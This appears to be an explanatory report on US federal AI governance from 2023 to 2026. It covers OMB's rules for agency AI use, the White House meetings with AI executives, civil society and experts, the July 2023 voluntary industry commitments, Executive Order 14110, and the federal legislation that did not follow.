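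2. Staff write an impact assessment. They set out the expected benefit, such as money saved, the people whom mistakes could hurt and the quality of the data. If past investigators mostly examined claims from certain neighbourhoods, for instance, the software may have learned to suspect everyone who lives there.
3. The agency tests the software in conditions as close as possible to real use. If the supplier won't share its code, staff can feed in sample claims and study the scores.
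4. An office that did not help develop the system reviews the assessment and the test results.
5. The agency checks whether the software makes more mistakes about some demographic groups than others, and whether it uses something like an address as a stand-in for race. If the agency cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it has to stop using the software for decisions.
6. Officials consult affected communities. They need not consult the people they are investigating, but they should consider when to ask civil society groups or academics.
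7. Once the software is running, the agency monitors it, reviews it at least once a year and trains staff not to trust the scores too readily. It also decides which actions, such as stopping a payment, need additional human oversight.
8. The agency tells claimants when the software leads to a decision against them, though it may wait if immediate notice would disrupt an active investigation. Where practicable, claimants can ask a person to reconsider.

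Claimants could not opt out of the software, because OMB exempted systems used only to prevent, detect or investigate fraud. The exemption is sensible, since dishonest claimants would be the most likely to opt out.

The main weakness of the process is that the agency supervises itself. The reviewer in the fourth step must be independent of the developers but can work for the same agency. Outsiders depend on the inventory to learn that the system exists.

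### What the inventories and audits found

Federal agencies were already keeping AI inventories before M-24-10, often badly. In its December 2023 audit, the GAO found that 15 agencies had to correct or complete theirs and that 12 had not carried out other duties, according to Biometric Update's *US agencies not complying with AI laws and rules*. Some listed projects did not involve AI.

In later inventories, the number of AI uses reported at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Generative AI accounted for 32 of these uses (about 6%) in 2023 and 282 (about 25%) in 2024. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that use across the government more than doubled in the same period. Some of the growth may reflect better record-keeping, and the figures do not show how many of the sensitive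 systems had gone through the required steps.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small companies, for example, ignored the inventory requirement for years. It published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first inventory, published two months late in March 2026, listed seven uses. Yet the agency had been using AI since at least 2021, when it introduced a machine-learning tool to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes, FedScoop reported. It has since discontinued the tool. The tool closely resembled the software in the example above, but a borrower could not have learned about it from a public inventory.

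The GAO recommended in May 2026 that the SBA adopt policies and procedures for meeting the inventory requirements. By then, federal law had required annual public inventories for more than three years.

### The 2025 replacement

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not cancel what agencies had done under it. OMB's memo M-24-10 stayed in force until April 3, 2025, when OMB replaced it with M-25-21. M-24-10's deadline for the minimum practices had passed only four months earlier, and systems with a one-year extension did not yet have to comply.

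The White House (2025) presented the change as a way to speed up adoption. Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing rules for agencies' slow progress. The new memorandum, which an archive of AI policies reproduces as AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), tells agencies to take a "pro-innovation approach" and buy American AI where they can. It nevertheless keeps most of the earlier system:

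| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers and annual public inventories | Required | Required |
| Uses under the strictest rules | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| Deadline for the minimum practices | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring and training | Required | Required |
| Human review and appeals | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
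| Separate assessment of equity and fairness | Required for rights-impacting AI | Dropped |
| Notice to people after an adverse decision | Required | Dropped |
| Choice of a human alternative | Required, with exceptions | Dropped |
| Pilot programmes in real conditions | No general exemption | Exempt on certain conditions |

Friedler and Selbst find the continuity more striking than the changes, which is fair as a description of the rules' structure. An agency must still stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices, and OMB still presumes that fraud detection is high-impact. Biden's White House had wanted the rules to serve as a model, and the next administration reused most of them despite opposing much of his AI policy.

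The lost notice matters a great deal, however, to the claimant in the fraud example. People can still appeal, but these rules no longer require the agency to tell them that software contributed to the decision, so they may not realise that there is a computer error to challenge.

Agencies must still describe any data on legally protected groups in their impact assessments, plan how to prevent unlawful discrimination and watch for violations of civil rights law, but they no longer have to correct lawful disparities that reduce equity. Trump also revoked the February 2023 equity order, from which M-24-10 had taken its definition of algorithmic discrimination.

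OMB also shortened the list of uses that it presumes need the strictest rules. The list no longer includes the protection of voting systems or many uses in education, such as detecting cheating. Such systems can still count as high-impact if they meet the general definition, but an agency has to decide that they do.

Another change made it easier for agencies to avoid the safeguards. M-24-10 let only the chief AI officer decide that a listed use did not meet the definition, but M-25-21 lets an "appropriate agency official" decide this and notify the chief AI officer in writing.

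### Disputes in 2026

The deadline for the minimum practices passed in April 2026. In late September the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) reported that the agency had not finalised an AI strategy, convened its AI board or set up a process for identifying high-impact uses. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a disagreement over a pilot programme to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general believed the programme, which was missing from the inventory, was high-impact. SBA managers said it was not, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

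The inspector general has the better case, because OMB names fraud detection on its list. OMB also states in M-25-21 that a use can be high-impact even with human oversight. The managers could argue that the software is not the "principal basis" for a decision because a flag only prompts an investigation and a person decides, but an investigator may rely heavily on the flag. Calling the programme a pilot would not be enough to exempt it, since the exemption requires limited scale and duration and a certification from the chief AI officer. The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

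Hiring raised a similar question. In August the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants would probably fall outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). But OMB's list includes pre-employment screening. The two positions are compatible if the AI only assists a recruiter who judges applicants independently, but agencies will find it hard to tell when a recruiter has stopped exercising independent judgement.

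The rules were also incomplete on privacy. The GAO compared OMB's guidance as of January 2026 with ten privacy problems that experts had identified and concluded that agencies needed more direction to protect sensitive data. A few months before the GAO's report, OMB had issued further purchasing rules, which require the AI that agencies buy to follow "unbiased AI" principles, ExecutiveGov reported.

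Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than any gap in the rules. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks what an AI system does (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). M-25-21 requires suitable human oversight for every high-impact use, and an agency that cannot provide the staff is supposed to switch the system off unless it has a waiver.

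## The complaint that civil society was left out

No advocate, union leader or independent researcher took part in the May 4 meeting. The White House readout lists ten officials and the four company heads as participants. But many of the risks officials named, such as biased hiring software, fall mainly on people outside the industry, and civil society groups had been documenting such harms for years.

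### Who objected at the time

It is hard to find explicit objections made that spring to the guest list. Some critics disliked the administration's policy but did not mention the guests. Public Citizen, for instance, wanted a moratorium on new generative AI, but it called the announcements "a useful step forward" and did not ask why only chief executives were coming.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Next Steps to Advance Equity and Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter of June 13, 2023 from more than 60 organisations, praised the administration's record on AI, including the May announcements. It also asked for "sustained public engagement" and for the communities that automated systems affect to have a say. This suggests the organisations wanted more consultation than they had seen, but the letter did not criticise the May 4 meeting.

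The nearest thing to an objection from that week is Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023), a May 8 letter from 16 women and non-binary technology experts. They included Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who had worked at Google; Safiya Noble, a UCLA professor who wrote a book on racism in search engines; and Jessica González, who co-led Free Press, a media advocacy group. They wrote that they "remain marginalized" in consultations about the risks of new technology and rejected the idea that only wealthy white men could decide which threats were existential.

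The letter is mostly about news coverage, particularly of Hinton, who had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existential" than his own. It does not mention the White House meeting. The accompanying press release, Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023), describes the meeting in two neutral sentences and then returns to Hinton. The letter is direct evidence that these researchers felt shut out of AI policy, but only indirect evidence that they objected to the meeting's guest list.

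People can object to an industry-only meeting for at least three reasons. Affected people may go unheard, companies may shape the rules they will have to follow, or the guests may gain status and access that others lack. A meeting could have any one of these faults without the others, and each would need different evidence to establish.

### Affected people had nobody to speak for them

This complaint assumes that people harmed by AI, or their advocates, know things that officials and executives do not, and that a discussion without them will miss or play down those things. Gebru and her co-signatories made a similar argument, citing refugees who lose the right to asylum and people who lose financial services because of bias. They asked policymakers to seek guidance from the communities that technology harms most.

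The public record contains no clear case of a harm that officials learned of only once advocates were present. Such a case would support the complaint. On July 12 civil society leaders told Harris about warehouse workers whose automated trackers pushed them to skip breaks and move too fast. Neither the May 4 readout nor the background call mentions workplace monitoring software, but officials already knew about it. On May 1 OSTP had asked the public for information about automated tools employers use to monitor and manage workers.

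The official had also listed bias in housing and employment the day before the meeting, so discrimination was on the administration's list despite the absence of advocates. Their absence may have affected how hard anyone pressed the chief executives about discrimination, but the readout does not record that.

Governments can also identify the people who need attention without hearing from them. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of American state AI committees, notes that New Jersey's committee recommended giving priority to underserved communities, while the contributors to its report came from state government, academia and the private sector.

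### The companies were advising on rules for themselves

The argument is that companies profit from light rules, and that officials were asking them what the rules should be and would give their answers too much weight. It does not depend on who else was in the room. Adding one union leader would have given officials a competing view, but it would not have removed the companies' interest in the outcome.

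The companies were trying to influence regulation. The Spokesman-Review reported in June that they were lobbying in Washington and elsewhere, suggesting possible rules while stressing that they had to be able to keep developing AI. Microsoft published a 42-page report on governing AI that May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’* (2023). On May 4, Biden asked the executives for advice.

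Establishing that their advice changed anything is much harder. It would require a record of what each executive proposed, to compare with later policy and with what other groups wanted. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) attempts something similar for six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. It sorts the participants by the interests they represented, such as industry, academia or civil society, and then looks for ideas about AI that reflected the industry's view of the public interest. Nobody can do this for the May 4 meeting, because the White House published no transcript.

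Officials also had good reason to consult the companies, which in 2023 knew more than anyone else about how their models worked. Officials who wrote rules without asking them would probably have made avoidable mistakes. The complaint is therefore more convincing as an objection to hearing only from companies than to hearing from them at all.

### Four companies gained standing and access

A president's time is scarce, and an invitation to the White House signals that a company is important. In a private meeting, its chief executive can also make a case that no rival or critic hears. This complaint about unequal access holds even if the companies gave excellent advice, and a competitor the White House also left out, such as Meta, could make it as easily as an advocacy group.

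Visitor logs, calendars and later invitations could show whether the four companies gained contact they would not otherwise have had. Some of the public record suggests they did. The executives agreed to keep engaging with the administration, and all four companies returned to the White House in July.

But the meeting probably added little to the largest companies' access to the White House. Executives from Microsoft and Google had already discussed AI with Biden in April as members of his science council. *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs* (Boak, 2023) reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, hosted a fundraiser for Biden's re-election campaign in June. Meta was left out of the May meeting but took part in the July event. Anthropic, a startup about two years old, probably gained much more from attending alongside Google and Microsoft.

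### The administration's reply

Before the meeting, the administration was already saying that it consulted people outside the companies. On the background call, McCabe asked whether this was the first meeting with these chief executives. An official told him that the administration was in "constant contact" with nonprofits and academic experts as well as companies, and that it needed "all those different perspectives". Another reporter, Mona Austin, asked whether any stakeholders from the intellectual property community were involved, and an official said they were among those the administration was talking to. The next day the White House said in its readout that the meeting was part of a "broader, ongoing effort" to engage advocates, civil rights organisations, communities and others.

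The officials on the call named no groups and gave no dates, so outsiders could not check their claim at the time. The claim was plausible because some advocates clearly knew the administration's work well and approved of it. Still, regular contact between staff and nonprofits is different from a meeting with the vice president, the chief of staff and the national security adviser.

The other part of the reply was that the executives had come to hear about their duties. On June 20, Biden said that he and Harris had convened the chief executives "to underscore their responsibility" for safe products (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Seizing the Opportunities and Managing the Risks*, 2023). Harris had also written about the companies' responsibilities in her May 4 statement.

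The guest list makes sense if the meeting was a warning, since an authority that warns a company about its conduct does not normally invite the company's critics to watch. But the meeting was not only a warning. The readout describes a "discussion" of three subjects on which officials and companies would have to work out what to do, and Biden's request for advice does not fit the role of someone imposing duties. The argument that the meeting was a warning is therefore most effective against the complaint about representation and least effective against the complaint that companies were advising on their own rules.

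### Biden's meeting in San Francisco on June 20

Almost seven weeks after the meeting with the chief executives, Biden met eight experts at the Fairmont hotel in San Francisco. Gangitano (2023), in *Pool Reports of June 20, 2023*, passed on the White House's list of them:

- Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, who had drawn attention to racist and sexist bias in AI
- Jennifer Doudna, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at the University of California, Berkeley
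- Oren Etzioni, former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI
- Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology and a prominent critic of social media
- Sal Khan, founder of the online education nonprofit Khan Academy
- Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI
- Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford
- Jim Steyer, founder of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media

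Prabhakar and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also attended. Biden spoke for about four minutes in front of reporters. He said he had "a lot to learn" and announced that Harris would meet civil rights leaders and consumer groups the next month. The reporters left at 1:17 p.m. and Biden's motorcade left the hotel at 2:50 p.m., so the private discussion lasted at most about an hour and a half.

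Journalists described the group differently. In the White House's *ICYMI* (2023), a digest of the coverage, the Washington Post's headline calls the guests "tech company critics", CNN describes the aim as a "non-industry perspective" and the AP calls them "technology leaders". Each description fits some of them. Li had led AI work at Google Cloud and had sat on Twitter's board, and Khan Academy was developing a tutor based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Buolamwini's work was the closest to the concerns of Gebru and her co-signatories. Nobody came from a union or one of the large civil rights organisations.

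Steyer, one of the guests, said the country could not let "a small handful of large companies" drive the future of AI, the Los Angeles Times reported. He also told Biden that young people could be the big winners or losers, because AI might worsen mental health problems.

Li and Reich described their own requests in an article published by their institute, Stanford HAI (2023). They complained that "big industry dominates" AI while government and universities play supporting roles. In the previous year, they wrote, industry had produced 32 significant breakthroughs, academia three and government none. They called for public investment modeled on NASA and for the National AI Research Resource, a planned supply of computing power for researchers. The British government's equivalent proposal, they wrote, was five times as large.

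The experts therefore mainly proposed public funding to counter the companies' dominance. They supported careful regulation, especially because of deepfakes, but warned that stifling innovation could let another country take the lead. The administration already favoured the research resource and had mentioned it in the May 4 readout, so on this point the experts were asking it to do more of what it had planned.

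### Harris's meeting on July 12

Harris met ten leaders of consumer, labour and civil rights organisations on July 12, in her ceremonial office next door to the White House. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* names them all:

| Guest | Organisation | Whom or what it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Maya Wiley | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | A coalition of civil rights groups |
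| Janet Murguía | UnidosUS | Latinos |
| Lisa Rice | National Fair Housing Alliance | Fair treatment in housing |
| Susan Henderson | Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund | Disabled people |
| Liz Shuler | AFL-CIO | Unions with nearly 13 million members |
| Jo Ann Jenkins | AARP | Older people |
| Alexandra Reeve Givens | Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) | Digital rights |
| Harlan Yu | Upturn | Fairness in the use of technology |
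| Mary Anne Franks | Cyber Civil Rights Initiative | Victims of online abuse |
| Sneha Revanur | Encode Justice | Young people |

Five of the ten people led groups that had signed the June 13 letter. None of the 16 signatories of the May 8 letter attended this meeting or the one in San Francisco.

Givens's remarks are the fullest public record of what any guest said at the three meetings. She warned that attention to generative AI and to the long-term risks of very capable models could distract officials from harms that were already happening. According to the text that CDT (2023) published, she then asked for three things:

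- a policy for all federal use, purchasing and funding of AI, based on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights
- orders on specific harms, such as new rules on how organisations with federal grants must show that their AI does not discriminate
- more guidance and enforcement by federal agencies, with a task force and shared technical resources to help them

In theGrio's *VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns* (2023), Wiley said she wanted "real meaningful regulation". She cited a health care algorithm that was biased against Black patients and an Amazon hiring program that discriminated against women. She argued that companies should find and prevent such problems early because people would rather avoid harm than sue over it. Shuler worried about government jobs, which had long helped Black workers into the middle class. She feared those workers could be disproportionately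 hurt if officials used AI to make government more efficient.

Prabhakar answered that many of these harms were "already against the law", and she pointed to the April statement by four enforcement agencies. She also said the administration was working with Congress on legislation. Her point about existing law only partly answered Wiley, who wanted action before anyone broke the law. Givens said in CyberScoop's *Civil society, labor and rights groups express concerns about AI* that the White House gave no immediate response when guests raised police use of AI.

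Harris was generally receptive. She rejected the "false choice" between innovation and protecting consumers, and said companies, government and nonprofits should work as "a community of folks", according to The Hill's *Harris huddles with civil rights leaders on AI* (2023). Wiley and Shuler both praised her afterward, which suggests the discussion was worthwhile, though they had reason to be polite if they hoped to be invited back.

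### Whether these meetings answered the complaints

| | May 4 | June 20 | July 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guests | Four chief executives | Eight experts | Ten leaders of organisations |
| Led by | Harris, with a visit from Biden | Biden | Harris |
| Other federal officials named | Nine | Prabhakar | Prabhakar, Neera Tanden (domestic policy) and Jen Klein (gender policy) |
| Days after May 4 | 0 | 47 | 69 |
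| Agreement on record | More work on safeguards; executives would keep engaging | None | More work on safeguards, involving civil society |

Biden spent more time with the experts in San Francisco than with the chief executives, whose meeting he visited only briefly. He did not see Harris's guests on July 12 because he was at a NATO summit in Lithuania. Those guests also met less senior officials than the executives had. Of the ten officials who attended on May 4, the July 12 readout lists only Harris and Prabhakar, not the chief of staff, the national security adviser or the commerce secretary.

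The July 12 guests had one advantage over the May guests. CyberScoop reported that staff from the Office of Management and Budget attended, along with staff from the national security and economic councils. OMB's director had missed the May meeting. The rules OMB was writing for federal agencies were the ones that Givens and the signatories of the June 13 letter most wanted to influence.

Timing mattered more for the companies' commitments. Boak reported on June 20 that the administration was seeking them, and seven companies announced theirs on July 21, nine days after Harris met the civil society leaders. That left the leaders little time to change the terms. Some of them may have given officials their views earlier, and union leaders had a separate listening session with the White House at the start of July, but neither meeting's readout mentions the commitments.

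The groups got a good part of what they wanted in OMB's final rules of March 2024. But the White House had announced plans for those rules on May 4, 2023, so the later meetings did not bring them about. The administration could not enact the preventive regulation of companies that Wiley requested on its own, and no such federal law followed.

The later meetings addressed the complaint about representation better than they addressed the others. Officials heard from unions and from advocates for disabled people, older people and many others, who gave examples of harm from people's lives. But they heard mostly from the heads of national organisations, not from people who had lost a job or a benefit because of software. Consultation also does not guarantee influence. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which examines public consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States, argues that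 policymakers were not really listening to citizens' concerns.

Separate meetings do much less to counter the companies' interest in shaping the rules that apply to them. Officials heard competing views, but the critics never learned what the chief executives had proposed, so they could not reply. OMB, by contrast, published a draft of its rules and let anyone comment. The White House could have published the companies' suggestions for comment too, or at least released a list of them.

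The four companies' advantage in standing and access shrank but did not disappear once Biden and Harris had met other people, including some of the industry's best-known critics. The chief executives had their meeting first, met more of the president's senior advisers at once and had an agreement to keep talking. The July 12 readout also includes a call for further work with civil society, but no similar promise of continued meetings.

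### The same objection to the Senate's forums

In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, began a series of nine closed "insight forums" on AI, and this time critics objected openly to the guest list. Venkatasubramanian, the former White House adviser, was glad that Congress was consulting people, but he said in The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* that the "dominance of industry perspectives" at the first forum showed whose voices Congress took more seriously. Shuler and Wiley were guests there, so he was objecting to the balance of the group rather than to a complete absence of civil society. The critics at that forum could at least answer the chief executives in person, which none of the three White House meetings had allowed.

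Others thought the forums had failed entirely. Kak and Myers West, who led the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called them a "stalling tactic" after the senators behind the forums published their policy proposals in 2024. They said the senators had diverted the momentum for regulation into a "closed door industry-dominated process".

The objection came up again in October 2024, when advocates complained in a letter on the National Consumer Law Center's website that a White House roundtable on AI data centres was "notably devoid of input" from climate, labour and consumer groups (NCLC, 2024). The administration had consulted labour and consumer leaders about AI in the summer of 2023, but it had not routinely invited them to its meetings with the industry.

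## From the meeting to the July 2023 commitments

After the May 4 meeting, Harris said she looked forward to "the follow through and follow up in the weeks to come", according to GovConWire's *Vice President Kamala Harris, Tech Industry CEOs Meet to Discuss AI Safety*. She did not specify what the companies were to do. On July 21, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. The administration later presented these commitments as a result of the meeting.

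### From May to July

The chief of staff's office had been holding AI meetings two or three times a week since early spring, so the follow-up did not need a new team. In June, an official told The Hill that Zients "is overseeing a process to rapidly develop decisive actions", and UPI wrote that White House staff were seeking new commitments from leading developers. *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023), a White House digest of press coverage, includes both reports.

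On June 20, Diamond reported, citing a senior official, that companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would probably announce privacy and safety commitments by July, "crafted in coordination with the White House". This is the clearest sign of talks with the companies. Less than seven weeks after the meeting, the talks had gone far enough for an official to predict their outcome and timing. The official also promised "appropriate methods" to make the companies keep their word, but Diamond's report does not describe any.

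Amazon, Inflection and Meta joined the four companies from the May meeting in making the July commitments. On September 12 Raimondo and Zients hosted more industry leaders to announce another round, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). That brought the total to 15 companies.

On August 9 DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, announced a separate project, a competition to find and fix software flaws with AI. CSET lists the four original companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as partners in the competition.

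### The three topics in the July text

The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. Five of them correspond to the topics of the May meeting, which were openness, evaluation and security:

| Topic in May | What the companies promised in July | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Openness with the public | A report on each significant new model, covering safety tests, limitations, effects on fairness and results of adversarial testing | Training data, and when the report had to appear |
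| Openness with policymakers | To "work toward" sharing information about risks with governments and each other, and to set up or join a forum for this | What to share, and how soon |
| Evaluation | Internal and external red-teaming for every major release | Who the outside testers would be, and what result would stop a release |
| Security against theft | Limits on staff access to unreleased models, a programme to detect insider threats, and secure storage | How secure the storage had to be |
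| Security against other weaknesses | Bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who report problems | The size of the rewards, and any deadline for repairs |

The plans for evaluation were much more specific in July than in May. The companies agreed to pay significant attention to whether a model could help someone make biological, chemical or radiological weapons or find and exploit software flaws, and whether it could control physical equipment or copy itself. They also agreed to test for bias. A model's ability to copy itself is part of the concern about people losing control of AI, which the official papers from May had not mentioned.

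But the companies did not agree on a pass mark, so a company could run every test, discover a dangerous ability and still release the model without breaking the red-teaming commitment. It was also unclear who the outside testers would be. Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), an NPR report, gave only the DEF CON event as an example of third-party testing. That example fits poorly because the White House had presented DEF CON as a test of existing systems, while the red-teaming commitment covered new ones.

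The promised reports went much further on openness than anything in the May readout, but the companies did not promise to describe their training data. They could also leave out test results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. That exception is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could be dangerous, but each company would decide for itself when to use it.

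The most practical promises concerned the security of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has in effect copied the model, so the companies promised to limit access to staff whose jobs required it. The promise covered only unreleased weights, so Meta could keep publishing its models' weights for anyone to download.

The other three commitments had less to do with the May topics. The companies would develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated sound and images, but not text, and would apply them only to systems introduced after the labelling technology was ready. They would prioritize research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy. They would also support AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, which most of them had good reasons to do anyway. Neither of the last two commitments includes a measure that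 outsiders could use to show that a company had failed.

A clause on scope weakened the commitments. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. The promises on red-teaming, reports and weights therefore did not cover any product on sale that day, including the chatbots that had prompted the May meeting. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written for the research organisation GovAI, describes this explicit focus on frontier models as notable.

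The clause was also ambiguous about what "current" meant. If it meant July 2023, the commitments would cover nearly every later flagship model. If the frontier moved with each release, a company could avoid the commitments by launching a model slightly weaker than its rival's best.

The companies may not have had to change much. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, suggested that they might already be following most of the commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, were already red-teaming their models. For these two, the July commitments may mainly have turned existing practices into public promises, making them more embarrassing to drop.

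### Evidence that the meeting led to the commitments

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, has given the most direct account. In a June 2024 podcast interview, he told the Washington AI Network (2024) that Biden and Harris had brought in the chief executives in May 2023 "to talk about the need for voluntary commitments". He said officials "then worked with them on those commitments", and the companies came back in July. If he is right, the commitments were a purpose of the meeting.

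Buchanan had worked at the White House since 2021 and was well placed to know, but he is not on the list of participants and became special adviser only in June 2023. He was also speaking a year later about a success of his own administration. The readout that the White House (2023) published on the day of the meeting does not mention a plan for voluntary commitments. Officials may have kept quiet about a plan the companies had not yet accepted, or Buchanan may have made the sequence sound more deliberate than it was.

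The administration had made a bolder claim in November 2023, when the White House wrote in a fact sheet about Harris's trip to Britain that she had convened the chief executives in May, "resulting in voluntary commitments from 15 leading AI companies". Only four of those companies had been at the meeting. The fact sheet was also meant to promote Harris's record on technology, so it is weak evidence that the meeting led to the commitments.

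Sources outside the government confirm that officials took an active part in the process that led to the commitments. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* describes it as "coordinated by the White House", and AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) uses the word "brokered". But the officials' involvement does not show that the process began on May 4.

Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Inflection, said in 80,000 Hours' *Getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* that being "at the table" as one of the seven companies meant Inflection could help shape the outcome and put ethics and safety at the forefront. Inflection had not been invited to the May meeting, so a company did not need to attend it to sign the commitments or, if Suleyman was right, to have some influence.

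Barack Obama also met AI industry leaders and pressed them on national security, bias and discrimination, according to an aide of his cited in Landers and Barr (2023), *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*. The Daily Beast's *Biden Reportedly Asked Obama to Help With AI Plan* cites NBC News for the more specific claim that Obama helped lay the groundwork for companies to accept testing before release. Biden and Obama discussed AI over lunch in June. Aides have an obvious interest in crediting their bosses, and Landers and Barr do not date Obama's talks with the industry, so his influence on the commitments is as hard to measure as that of the May meeting.

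The companies also had their own reasons. Diamond noted in June that most leading AI companies were asking Washington to regulate them, though their proposals and motives differed. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, told Michigan Public that big companies love such agreements because they are already established and newcomers have no say.

The meeting probably helped bring about the commitments. It raised the subject with the four people who could commit their companies, and all four companies signed. But Zients's office was already at work before May 4, and three companies that hadn't attended also signed, so a similar agreement might well have come about without the meeting. A draft of the commitments from before May 4 would considerably weaken the case that the meeting led to them, while a first proposal sent to the companies just afterward would support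 Buchanan's account.

### The reporting duties in Executive Order 14110

In July 2023 Zients told NPR that the administration would use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments. NPR found no exact plan for doing so. The FTC could perhaps have treated a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, but a phrase like "work toward" would have made such a case difficult to bring.

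Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results and other information. Unlike the voluntary July commitments, the order was legally binding (Fortune, 2023). It relied on the Defense Production Act, which Buchanan described as a "wartime authority". *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) lists cloud providers, which rent out computing power, among the companies that had to share information.

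As Buchanan described the system, the new AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, would publish guidance on testing, such as how to check whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop. The Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security held the legal authority, would base its questions to the companies on that guidance. The companies would then have to hand over much more detailed test information than they published, before releasing the model.

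This duty to report fell well short of pre-release review. Buchanan said that the order "doesn't limit what they can develop". Axios' *AI+* (2023) noted that the order included no licensing and did not make companies disclose their sources of training data or the size of their models. When the podcast's host asked about training data, Buchanan said the government had no legal authority to make companies publish it. He said the same about requiring them to make their AI systems more secure.

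Of the three topics from May, only openness with policymakers became a legal duty for companies, under the order's reporting rules. In July it had been among the vaguest promises. Openness with the public and protection against theft remained voluntary.

The duty lasted less than 15 months because Trump revoked the order after taking office in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The July commitments were separate from the order, so they did not end with it. The companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" took effect, and no such federal regulations have taken effect.

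### The legislation that did not follow

On the eve of the July announcement, Zients said in Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* that a law would be needed to pay for government experts, give regulators authority over the companies and "hardwire these actions so that they're enduring". His deputy, Bruce Reed, said that government would have to do a lot more and that he thought the companies recognised this. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* promised an executive order and work on bipartisan legislation. The administration delivered the order within about three months, but Congress did not pass the legislation, and the next president could cancel the order without Congress.

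Altman, who had also expected Congress to act, told Axios in September 2026 why he thought it had not. He said that the technology moved quickly, that people found it hard to "regulate the right things and not slow down innovation", and that it seemed very hard to get Congress to do big things. This explanation is plausible but leaves out the AI companies' own lobbying, which Altman, as the head of one of them, was unlikely to emphasize.

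Some members of Congress had also lowered their expectations. "Don't expect Congress to legislate these risks away," Sam Liccardo, a Democratic representative from California, wrote in *AI doesn't need a regulator, it needs a referee*, an article published by his office. Colleagues had proposed federal versions of California's requirements that frontier developers publish safety protocols, independent evaluations and test results. Liccardo called these good first steps but doubted they would make people much safer, because tests of models were not very reliable. He preferred a government "referee" that would compare products to determine which were safest, instead of setting rules that each product had to meet before sale.

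The California requirements resemble the public reporting that companies promised in July 2023, except that they are law in one state. The Trump administration wanted Congress to override state AI laws. In April 2026, a speaker on a podcast transcribed by Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) said the White House's legislative recommendation was three pages long and combined very broad preemption of state laws with "very little in the way of federal policy". The recommendation would have no effect unless Congress passed it.

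In late 2026 no federal law specifically required the developer of a frontier model to test it, report the results to the government or get approval before releasing it. General laws, such as those against discrimination and deceptive business practices, still applied. The government did review models before release, but only by agreement with their developers. Under the Trump administration's procedure, a company could give officials access to a model for up to 30 days. OpenAI did this with Astra, the first model it had placed in its "critical" category for cyber capabilities. Altman told Axios that the review was voluntary but that "we of course did it."
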